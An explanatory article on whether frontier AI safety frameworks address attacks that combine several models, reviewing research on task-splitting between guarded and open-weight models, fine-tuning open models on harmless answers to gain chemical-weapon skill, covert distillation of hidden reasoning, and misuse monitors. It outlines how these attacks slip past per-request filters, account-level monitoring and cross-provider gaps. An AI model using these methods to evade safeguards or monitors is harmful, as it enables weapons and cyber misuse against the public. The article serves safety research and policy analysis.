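# Do frontier AI safety frameworks cover attacks that combine several models?

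## Safety frameworks and attacks that use more than one model

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy stating when a developer of highly capable AI models would consider a model dangerous and what protections it would then apply. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since published their own. Under these policies, developers mostly test and protect one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. For example, a strong, well-protected model may refuse to help with a weapon but still teach chemistry very well, while a weaker model that anyone can download and alter may refuse nothing but lack the knowledge to help. Someone who combines the two can sometimes get help that neither would have provided alone.

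### What a safety framework contains

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023 and keeps a comparison of them. The December 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the frameworks of twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

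Companies have several reasons to publish safety frameworks. Sixteen developers promised to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By METR's count, at least eight of the twenty had not published one. Anthropic also hoped that other companies would borrow from its example, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research institute on AI governance, describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

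The frameworks differ a good deal, but most start from capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous. Under Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which METR compared with other frameworks in December 2025, OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. This extra help is called uplift, and most thresholds for misuse are based on some form of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, has a similar threshold for systems that significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The threats that appear most often across the twelve frameworks are biological weapons,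 cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Developers test a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the usual procedure in two stages. The developer first assesses what the model can do. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds protections, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead with training or release. For example, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company said this required stronger safeguards.

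All twelve companies in METR's comparison include some protection for deployed models in their frameworks. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also run classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that scan users' messages and the main model's answers and block what looks dangerous. They check who customers are before unlocking sensitive uses, and they monitor how models are used. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic described a slower second review of conversations after they take place and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.

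Weight security addresses a different problem, the theft of the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, with no classifier and no monitoring. METR found rules on weight security in eleven of the twelve frameworks, all but Naver's. Only nine have explicit capability thresholds, and only seven companies say they intend to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it.

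These frameworks change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI was looking to revise its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

### Models behind a service and models anyone can download

Most people who use a model such as Claude or GPT don't have a copy of it. They send text to the developer's computers through an app or a programming interface (an API) and receive text back. Because the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can filter the text, keep records, close accounts and fix weaknesses quickly. Here, a "safeguarded model" means a model offered with protections of this kind.

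An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has released for anyone to download, run and retrain. The developer's classifiers and monitoring run on its own servers, so a downloaded model has only the safeguards trained into its weights. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo that safety training. An attacker may not have to do this work, because other people have already published altered models. The experiments in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) used downloaded versions of open-weight models that somebody else had altered so that they never refuse.

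The guarded model tends to be the stronger one, partly because a company that has spent heavily on its best model has a commercial reason to sell access to it and keep the weights private. The frameworks also encourage this, because a rule that a company must protect a dangerous model's weights from theft is hard to reconcile with releasing them. This tendency could weaken. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that an attacker gains from combining models when their strengths differ and complement each other. If the best open-weight model knew everything that the best guarded model knows, an attacker would have no reason to use the guarded one.

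### Distillation

Several of the routes between models depend on distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). For example, a bicycle shop that wants a cheap chatbot for its website could write a few thousand questions that customers might ask, have a large commercial model answer them, and train a small model on the questions and answers. The student would then answer customers much as the teacher would and cost far less to run, even though the shop never had the teacher's weights.

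A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model writes while working out an answer. If the teacher model's trace shows how it worked out that a certain tyre fits a certain wheel, the student model can learn the method as well as the answer. Developers usually hide the full trace from users. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that others want traces because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes them especially valuable as training data.

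The student does not automatically inherit the teacher's protections. A classifier is a separate program, so it isn't part of the answers the student learns from. Those answers include refusals only when somebody asks for something forbidden, and the bicycle shop never did. A student trained on helpful answers therefore learns the skill but hardly any of the safety behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (February 2026) states that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but have learned little, if any, of the source model's safety training. Whoever trains the student can add safeguards afterwards, but distillation doesn't require them to.

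Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own large models, and the licences of some open models let outsiders distil them. The Forum uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for training on a model's outputs obtained through covert or indirect access, often against the developer's terms of use.

### The routes between models

The table lists four ways an ability or behaviour can pass from one model to another. "The first developer" is the company whose model is the source. That model is usually the stronger and better guarded of the two.

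| Route | What passes between the models | When the models are combined | What the first developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a task (decomposition attack) | Solutions to the hard but harmless parts of a harmful task | Every time the attacker does the task | A few ordinary requests, with the harmful part missing |
| Training on harmless answers (elicitation attack) | Skill in a harmless subject close to the harmful one | Once, in training; afterwards the open-weight model works alone | Many harmless questions on one subject, and nothing of the training that follows |
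| Harvesting outputs and reasoning (adversarial distillation) | Broad abilities, in the form of answers, reasoning traces and judgements of other answers | In training, usually on a large scale | Heavy traffic, often spread over many accounts, and prompts that try to draw out hidden reasoning |
| Poisoned data | An unwanted behaviour, buried in training material | When someone trains the second model on that material | Little or nothing, unless the attacker used the first developer's service to write the material |

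In the attack that Jones and colleagues studied, the attacker asks a weak model for harmless tasks related to a harmful one, has a strong model solve them, and gives the solutions to the weak model as worked examples. Alternatively, a person can split up the harmful task by hand. Unlike in a jailbreak, the strong model never produces anything malicious and its refusals work as its developer intended, so the developer cannot stop the attack just by making refusals harder to break.

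Kaunismaa and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, combined models at an earlier stage, during training. They collected a safeguarded model's answers on harmless chemistry and trained an open-weight model on them, which made the open-weight model better at tasks related to chemical weapons. Once the attacker has the answers, they no longer need the safeguarded model. A developer who notices a decomposition attack can therefore interrupt it by closing the attacker's account, but closing the account won't stop an elicitation attack like this one if the attacker already has the data.

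Output harvesting uses the same technique for wider aims, though the two overlap. Harvesting tends to differ in its volume and in the effort to reach hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes operators who extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking encryption, compromising a database or having direct access to stored conversations. A company could therefore have excellent security for its weights while outsiders copy a good part of the model's capabilities by querying it. Harvesting is also hard to detect because, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, people use every common harvesting method for innocent purposes too.

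Poisoned data differs from the other attacks in the table because the attacker may aim to create a hidden flaw in someone else's model, and the person running that model may not know about it. The table includes it because developers now train models on text written by other models, so anything an attacker plants in that text can pass from one model to the next. The developer training on the text has the best chance of noticing, since they can at least inspect it first.

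### Copying a product and passing on a danger

Public discussion of distillation tends to conflate two complaints. The first is that a competitor has copied a product. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI, under its Services Agreement, generally bars customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. A company that does so anyway saves research costs at OpenAI's expense, and OpenAI can seek a remedy through contracts and the courts. The second complaint is that a dangerous ability has reached a model that will use it for anyone. This harms the public whether or not the teacher model's developer loses sales.

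Commercial copying and safety risk can each occur without the other. A competitor might copy a model's prose style and spreadsheet skills, then add careful safeguards to the result. That might breach a contract, but it would hardly endanger anyone. Conversely, a set of outputs can pose a safety risk and still be too small to support a rival product. Kaunismaa and colleagues built most of their training sets from 5,000 harmless molecules. By comparison, IBTimes UK reports that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 accounts. A developer whose alarms respond to commercial copying, and so to volume, could easily miss the smaller collection.

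The usual definitions of adversarial distillation do little to identify dangerous cases. OpenAI's September account defines it as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. This definition depends on permission, so it covers harmless copies as well as dangerous ones. The companies that warn about distillation also lose money by it, so a count of stolen exchanges is weak evidence of danger. Testing whether the student model can do harmful things it could not do before would give better evidence. OpenAI has begun such work with an internal study. It trained students from the same starting model on what users normally see, and measured how much more cyber capability a student gained when it also had the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

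Safety frameworks should be judged against the second complaint because they exist to deal with danger to the public. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its framework that what matters is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", but it is referring to competition between developers, in which careless developers would set the pace if careful ones paused. Kaunismaa and colleagues use "ecosystem-level" for a different risk, in which an attacker uses the guarded model as one of their tools.

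Jones and colleagues describe an attacker who has a set of models, chooses one at each turn, sees its answer, and succeeds as soon as any answer does the harm he intended. When the set contains one model, this is the ordinary misuse that developers already test for. They concluded in 2024 that assessing models individually, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did under their public policies, misses some of the misuse risk. The companies have rewritten those policies since, some of them several times. Would a developer that follows its current framework to the letter, and judges each of its models alone, notice any of the four routes?

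## Splitting a harmful task between models

Jones and colleagues tested decomposition attacks on models current in early 2024. In these attacks, the guarded model did only the hard but harmless work, and a weak model did the rest.

Each request to the guarded model can be harmless even when the final result is harmful. Suppose a village holds a treasure hunt and forbids anyone to help contestants find the prize. One contestant's clue says the prize lies where the tip of the church tower's shadow falls at noon on 21 June. She asks a surveyor, who follows the rules, how high the sun is at noon in late June and how to calculate the length of a shadow from the height of the object casting it. He explains both, as he would to a gardener deciding where to plant tomatoes. Her nephew, who ignores the rules but knows no geometry, then puts the tower's height into the formula and paces out the distance.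 The surveyor broke no rule, and his answers didn't contain the prize's location. He never saw the clue, so he had no way to tell that she was looking for the prize.

### How much a pair of models gains

In manual decomposition, a person decides how to divide the task. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to produce working programs with a security weakness planted in them. They asked a guarded model for the program without mentioning the weakness, then had a weak model add it. They tested 300 combinations of program and weakness, using three versions of Claude 3 as guarded models and five open-weight models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families as weak models. In another experiment, they had DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, draw a person in some scene, then used the open-weight Stable Diffusion 1.5 to add nudity.

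Automated decomposition suits work that a person can't easily divide. The weak model itself generates three harmless tasks for the guarded model. The researchers applied this method to 130 requests for hacking scripts and to tweets meant to turn particular people against a politician.

Each model also attempted the tasks alone, both in one go and by doing all the parts itself. The table gives the better of the two results, which helps separate the benefit of a second model from the benefit of dividing the work.

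| Task | Weak and guarded model | Weak model alone | Guarded model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a planted weakness | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Program with a planted weakness | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Explicit image, ordinary activity | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Explicit image, unrealistic setting | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
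| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

The paper's headline 43% comes from the pair with the largest gain. Mistral 7B scored higher with the same partner, but it could already do a quarter of the tasks alone. Mixtral gained little on the programming task (25.3% alone, 31.3% with Opus), and Llama 2 13B scored only 4% even with Opus's help. The gain therefore depends a lot on the weak model, which has to be poor enough to need help but good enough to use it. Success generally rose when either model in the pair was stronger. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing combinations after release, since any new model could be dangerous when paired with an existing one.

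On the hacking tasks, Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus refused at least 96% of the time, while the Mistral models answered 99% of the time, but usually with code that didn't work. For the tweets, GPT-4 played the people whose opinions the attacker wanted to change. The pair's advantage over either model alone grew from 5% to 33% when the same tweets had to sway two people at once.

These results have clear weaknesses. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking tasks and GPT-4 marked them, because expert marking of 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. The researchers also made little effort to jailbreak the guarded models, so for some tasks a good jailbreak might have worked better than a second model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) add in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the original paper's example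 tasks, so an attacker using those models would have no reason to split these tasks up.

### Why limiting leaks costs usefulness

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) would class the treasure hunter as an inferential adversary. This kind of adversary wants to learn something forbidden, and succeeds to the extent that a model's answers make them surer of it, whatever each answer looks like on its own. A security adversary, such as a jailbreaker, succeeds only if the model produces a forbidden output. A safety test that checks single answers for forbidden content will find only attacks of this second kind.

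Measuring a leak therefore means looking at what the attacker knows before and after. Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, with a small language model as the attacker. They recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer before the attack ($p_0$) and afterwards ($p_1$), and defined the leakage as

$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

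The logarithm alone would give the same score to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. But in the second case the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. Multiplying by $p_1$ corrects for this, so with natural logarithms the rise to 0.9 scores about 1.98 and the rise to 0.009 scores about 0.02.

The experiment used 744 questions that automatic filters had flagged as dangerous. A small model broke each question into innocuous subquestions, sent them to a much larger model protected by several filters, and assembled the answers. This method leaked more information than PAIR, an established automated jailbreak, and triggered the filters less often. It also worked against a version of Llama 3.1 70B whose developers had tried to remove the hazardous knowledge itself.

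A developer could defend against this by capping the expected leakage over all of a user's questions. Glukhov and colleagues show mathematically that such a cap also makes the model less useful to honest users. Another difficulty is that leakage depends on the user's prior beliefs, $p_0$, which the developer can't observe. A novice may learn much from an answer that contains nothing new to a chemist, so a developer who assumes that every user is a novice will withhold a lot from chemists.

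The mathematics is more convincing than the choice of questions. Brown and colleagues found that two versions of Claude refused less than 0.1% of the questions in the original collection, and that splitting such questions up made the answers worse. The experiment's filters were evidently stricter than the models' own refusals.

### Results on newer models

Claude 3, Llama 2 and DALL-E 3 are long superseded, but other researchers have since run similar attacks on later models. For their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues wanted questions that a guarded model refuses, a weak model gets wrong, and a strong model without safeguards can answer. About 1% of their generated candidates passed all three filters, which left 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. They measured uplift as the attack's success rate minus that of the weak model alone.

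GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. The splitting method of Jones and colleagues reached 45.3%, and an improved version 50.6%, with Qwen2.5-7B as the weak model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, scored 64.7% when asked directly, and jailbreaks did better than splitting. So splitting has the largest advantage over jailbreaks where refusals are strongest.

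The comparison with jailbreaks is a little unfair, though, because a refused jailbreak scores zero, while the weak model in a decomposition attack still gives a final answer and will sometimes guess correctly. The weak model's score from guessing is therefore the right baseline for the 50.6%, and the researchers subtract it. The gain was modest on a smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on making a phishing kit and making an incendiary weapon. They sent the same parts in a single request, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. Average success rose from 18.7% with a single request to 26% over several turns and 37.4% in separate sessions, and refusals fell. Splitting made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each attack used models from only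 one family, so the experiment repeats the splitting but not the pairing of a strong model with a weak one.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The leading commercial agents refused most of the tasks when given them whole, but few of the parts when the tasks were split. Three classifiers known as guard models labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. This is expected, because the researchers designed the parts to be harmless in isolation, but it means that a filter on single requests would have very little to block.

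*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the pairing. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of a set of hard security exercises alone, but solved 36.7–40.0% when it gave narrow, ordinary-looking jobs to copies of GPT-5.2. The result shows that a weak model can direct a stronger one without telling it the goal. Because these were practice exercises, which GPT-5.2 might not have refused, the result doesn't measure how much harm the stronger model's refusals would otherwise have prevented.

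Attackers are unlikely to lose access to the weaker model in the pair, since safeguards on open-weight models are still much easier to remove, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Attackers have also split harmful tasks outside the laboratory. Brown and colleagues cite a campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets and divided the operation into small jobs that looked harmless. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

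### Watching one user's requests together

The obvious response is to judge a user's requests together, since judging them one at a time worked badly in the 2025 benchmark. Detectors are usually scored by AUC, the probability that they rank a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A standard guard model scored 0.60 on the parts of split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

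Brown and colleagues then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model read them together. When the reader was a capable model, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. An attacker could still raise the number of false alarms by mixing in many harmless requests.

Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, is meant to withstand this kind of dilution. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack, such as a form that captures passwords. The system ticks off each component a user has obtained, in any session, and never removes a tick. It flags the user once the ticks cover a set share of any one attack's components. Harmless sessions add no ticks, so they can't hide the ones already there. But the system can only recognise attacks whose components someone has listed.

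In the most recent results, monitors were better at detecting harmful conversations than at flagging them at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups on conversations in which an agent works through a split task. When allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, most set-ups caught 78–96% of the harmful ones. For monitors that judged the agent's actions, the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 33–50% of cases. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

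An early flag stops the attack but cuts off a customer on thin evidence. A 10% false-alarm rate would be intolerable on a service with millions of users. Pramod and colleagues caution that the detection scores don't show these monitors are ready to control real traffic. Their conversations were synthetic and their main tests had no attacker trying to avoid detection, so the monitors could well perform worse in practice.

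### Several accounts, several companies

Monitoring a user's history depends on knowing which requests come from the same user. Brown and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that an attacker could rotate between accounts, but noted that each new account takes effort and may need a new means of payment, and that the rotation may look suspicious to the company. Isak and Dressman left the study of attackers who use several accounts to future work.

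The 2026 study by Brown and colleagues addresses this case directly. Their monitor groups similar conversations from all accounts as they arrive, and when a group becomes suspicious enough, a language model reviews it. The researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81.1–87.2% of attacks while refusing something in 2–3% of harmless conversations. A conventional monitor caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% and the conventional one 55%, at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that rate would interrupt about 14,700 of them.

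This improvement is real but limited. It came from similarities between the parts of an attack, and testers found that changing the vocabulary could scatter those parts across different groups and delay the review. The researchers changed the design in response, but still say that a determined attacker can hide evidence and complete part of a task. The monitor's advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and attacks would make up far less than 1% of real traffic.

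Pooling accounts helps only within one company. If an attacker sends one part of a task to Claude, another to GPT and runs the rest on their own computer, each company sees only a fragment at most. Kothamasu and colleagues raise this objection to monitoring by user, and Isak and Dressman suspect that choosing a different model for each part would make a stronger attack than the one they tested. The 2026 monitor caught most attacks from the guarded model's side alone, without access to the open-weight model's instructions. But every request to a guarded model in that experiment went to the same service, and none of these studies tested a monitor on an attack divided between providers. All of them also assume that the attacker needs the guarded model during the attack. That assumption fails once an open-weight model has been trained on the guarded model's answers.

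## Training an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers

An elicitation attack relies on a harmless skill carrying over to a harmful task. Suppose a calligraphy teacher refuses to help anyone forge a signature but teaches pupils to copy old manuscripts. After copying a few hundred pages, one pupil is good enough at imitating handwriting in general that he can produce a passable version of the mayor's signature.

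A language model could learn in the same way if it is limited mainly by weak chemistry skills and the harmful task needs much the same skills as harmless ones. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this in a paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Training an open-weight model on a stronger, guarded model's harmless answers closed roughly 40% of the gap between them. The meaning of that figure depends heavily on how the researchers measured the gap.

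### How the experiment worked

The attacker chooses questions in a harmless field close to the harmful one, collects the guarded model's answers, and trains an open-weight model on the questions and answers. In most of the experiments, the guarded model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The open-weight models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, where the number before "B" is the approximate size in billions of parameters.

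Dangerous material in the training data would have made it hard to tell what effect the harmless answers had. The researchers had a model rate each chemical three times for its usefulness in weapons, and they dropped any chemical with an average above 2 out of 5. A real attacker would have no reason to do this, but the filter let the experiment test what would happen if a developer blocked every directly dangerous question. How well it did so depends on how accurate the model's ratings were.

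The students then attempted eight tasks that Sharma, Tong and colleagues had written in 2025 to test a classifier system at Anthropic. The tasks cover making, purifying and weaponising chemical agents, producing them at larger scale, and taking safety precautions. The researchers were therefore measuring help that a leading developer had tried to prevent. They haven't published the tasks in full. One of the eight, however, is mainly about a biological agent, which affects some of the results below.

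The researchers ran two controls to test whether the guarded teacher matters. In the first, they trained the open-weight model on questions and answers it had written itself. Without a stronger teacher, any improvement would come from the training procedure. In the second, they trained it on free school and undergraduate chemistry textbooks, to see whether public information would work as well. The amounts of text were similar: 9.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, between 7.1 and 8.9 million from the open-weight models, and 14 million from the textbooks.

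### Performance gap recovered

The main measure is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Let $m(W)$ be the weak model's score before training, $m(F)$ its score after training (F for "fine-tuned"), and $m(S)$ the strong model's score. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

Suppose the weak model scores 1.0, the trained model 1.78 and the strong model 3.0. Training has added 0.78 points to a model that started 2.0 points behind, so it has recovered 0.78/2.0, or 39%, of the gap. PGR is negative if training makes the model worse, and above 100% if the trained model outscores the strong one.

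The strong model's score came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers jailbroke so that it would attempt the tasks. They calculated the PGR for each task and averaged the results, weighting every task equally. When the two original models score almost the same, the denominator of the PGR is close to zero and the result is unstable. The researchers therefore excluded any task on which the strong model's lead was less than four times its standard error, a measure of how much the lead might vary by chance.

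PGR is a relative measure, so it can't show whether a model has become dangerous. Recovering 39% of the gap might improve a model's advice slightly but leave it useless, or it might supply the last missing step. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore claim only that if a guarded model is far above some dangerous level of ability, this kind of training could lift an open-weight model above that level too.

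### What improved the students

Every student improved when trained on Claude's answers. Llama 3.3 70B recovered the most, 38.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B the least, 24.7%. The two controls produced little improvement or made the models worse. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

| Material for Llama 3.3 70B | Source | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook passages | Public textbooks | −4.6% |
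| Textbook passages recast as questions and answers | Public textbooks | −1.7% |
| 20 worked examples in the prompt, with no training | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% |
| Harmless chemistry answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Harmless chemistry answers | Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |

The textbooks recast as questions and answers deal with the objection that Claude's data helped only because of its format. But neither textbook result supports the stronger claim that an attacker needs a guarded model, because undergraduate textbooks explain principles, while Claude was writing detailed laboratory procedures. A control using research-level public sources would have been harder to beat.

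The method in the row with worked examples resembles the automated decomposition attack of Jones and colleagues. Increasing the number of examples from 20 to 50 did not improve results further. Training did better, perhaps because it can use thousands of examples, while a prompt has room for only a few dozen. The researchers prepared the two sets of examples somewhat differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

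The researchers kept the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference point, so the 71.1% measures Llama's progress toward that model, not toward Claude 4 Opus. In the invented example, a student that recovers 71% of the gap between 1.0 and 3.0 scores 2.42. If the newer teacher scores 5.0, the student has recovered only 35.5% of the gap to that teacher. Keeping the same reference point shows how much the same open-weight model gains from a better teacher. On one task, Llama recovered about 180% of the gap, scoring well above the older Claude.

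Kaunismaa and colleagues found this improvement with each successive release they tested from Anthropic and from OpenAI. An open-weight model's weights don't change once people have downloaded them, but an attacker can get more out of them whenever a stronger teacher becomes available. A misuse test done at release therefore goes out of date, as it does with decomposition attacks.

More data also helped, but the student stopped improving after about 500 examples on some tasks and was still improving at 10,000 on others. According to the researchers' conference slides, a significant gain required about a thousand examples. An attacker could easily collect this many, and the researchers trained the student on only four to eight rented data-centre chips.

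#### Skill, style or facts

Llama might have picked up Claude's confident manner and thorough layout without learning any chemistry. To test this, the researchers trained Llama on Claude's answers in other subjects, which were similar in length and format. The gain fell quickly as the subject moved away from the target. It was 33.7% for organic chemistry that included synthesis (making compounds), 28.6% for organic chemistry without synthesis, 11.2% for inorganic chemistry, and 7.4% for inorganic synthesis. If Llama had only been copying a style, all of these subjects should have produced similar gains.

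Training on biology gave 16.9%, which is surprising beside the result for inorganic chemistry. The model trained on biology did particularly well on the task about a biological agent, which raised its average. Some tasks also call for general skills, such as handling hazardous materials safely, that a model could learn from many sciences.

The researchers see the fall in transfer as fairly good news for defenders, since restricting a narrow range of harmless knowledge might be enough. But that range covers ordinary organic chemistry, which students and industrial chemists use every day, so a developer who blocked it would refuse many honest customers.

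It is less clear what the student learned. For four tasks, the researchers checked whether Llama's answers contained a valid sequence of reactions, using 40 answers per task before training and 40 after. On one task the rate rose from 0% to 11%, so training on harmless data seems to have led the model to a harmful route it had not been giving before. The rate fell from 23% to 0% on another task and hardly changed on the other two. When the researchers supplied the correct sequence, the trained model usually used it at least as well as the untrained one, which suggests that part of the gain was a better general grasp of chemistry. The smallest gains were mostly on the synthesis tasks, where a particular missing fact can matter most.

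Training may partly repair damage caused by removing the model's refusals, but such repair could account for only about a tenth of the improvement. On 20 harmless research-level tasks, the original Llama scored 0.87, the version with its refusals removed scored 0.81, and that version scored 1.41 after training.

### How much the safeguards helped

The guarded model's refusals limit this attack somewhat, because harmful answers make better training data than harmless ones. Kaunismaa and colleagues jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce answers about chemical weapons, removed everything that mentioned the agents in the eight test tasks, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the rest. The trained model recovered 50.9% of the gap. Training on harmless answers about organic synthesis, generated in nearly the same way, recovered 33.7%. An attacker limited to harmless data therefore lost about a third of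 the gain ((50.9 − 33.7)/50.9 = 33.8%).

This 33.7% is about five percentage points lower than the 38.8% in the table, although the teacher, the student and the general subject are the same. The researchers built the earlier training set around a list of chemicals and the new one around topics. So the way an attacker builds the data set also affects the result.

The one-third reduction understates what safeguards do overall, because it compares two ways of training a weak model. If Claude had no safeguards, an attacker could ask it the harmful question directly and get the strong model's full performance without training anything. With safeguards, he has to train a substitute, which on these figures falls well short of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training also takes some time and money, though not much.

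Llama still recovered 49.0% of the gap when trained on harmless answers from a system with stronger classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks with few broad failures.

The researchers also argue that progress in the teachers matters more than the safeguards, because harmless data from Claude 4 Opus (71.1%) beat harmful data from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50.9%). They are probably right about the direction, but this comparison changes both the teacher and the method of building the data. The rise from 38.8% to 71.1% is cleaner evidence because the list of chemicals stayed the same. The researchers didn't train a student on harmful data from Claude 4 Opus, so nobody knows what share of the gain the safeguards would remove with that teacher.

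### How reliable the grading is

These percentages all come from scores for written answers, so their accuracy depends on the scoring. Sharma and colleagues had used rubrics, lists of technical keywords that a good answer should contain. An answer can get full marks on a rubric if it has the right words, even if its steps are in an impossible order. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap when scored with rubrics, compared with 38.8% on the stricter measure that Kaunismaa and colleagues developed and preferred.

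In that measure, called the anchored comparison, jailbroken models first write several reference answers, or "anchors", to each task. Another model extracts three or four subgoals that all of the anchors share. A judge, in this case a jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compares the answer under test with an anchor on each subgoal, looking for errors, missing detail and steps in the wrong order. The final score, averaged over subgoals and anchors, runs from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is as good as the anchors. The anchors don't have to be correct, because they serve only as a fixed point of comparison.

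To check the judge, the researchers paid chemists to compare 120 pairs of answers and say which would be more useful to a novice. The judge agreed with the chemists 88% of the time, while the rubrics agreed with them 75% of the time. A rule that picked the longer answer agreed 72% of the time, so the rubrics were hardly better than measuring length. The judge's scores also matched the strength of the chemists' preferences more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.43 for length and 0.32 for the rubrics.

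The 88% needs some qualification. The judge compared the two answers in each pair directly, whereas in the main experiments it compared each answer with anchors. The chemists saw only the four synthesis tasks, where the students mostly gained least. Only 18 of the 120 pairs compared the trained Llama with the untrained one, the comparison that matters most for the paper's claim. The judge was also less consistent when answers were close in quality. Across repeated comparisons, 76% of its points agreed when it compared Llama with Claude, but only about 60% when it compared two answers from Claude.

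In a second check, GPT-4.1 inserted realistic errors into good answers, for instance by changing a temperature or moving a step. The judge caught 50.9% of them (coincidentally the same figure as the harmful-data result) and lowered the score, while the rubrics caught 10.5%. The judge missed more than a quarter of even the most blatant errors. This is a serious weakness because, as the paper stresses, one small mistake in this subject can ruin a whole procedure.

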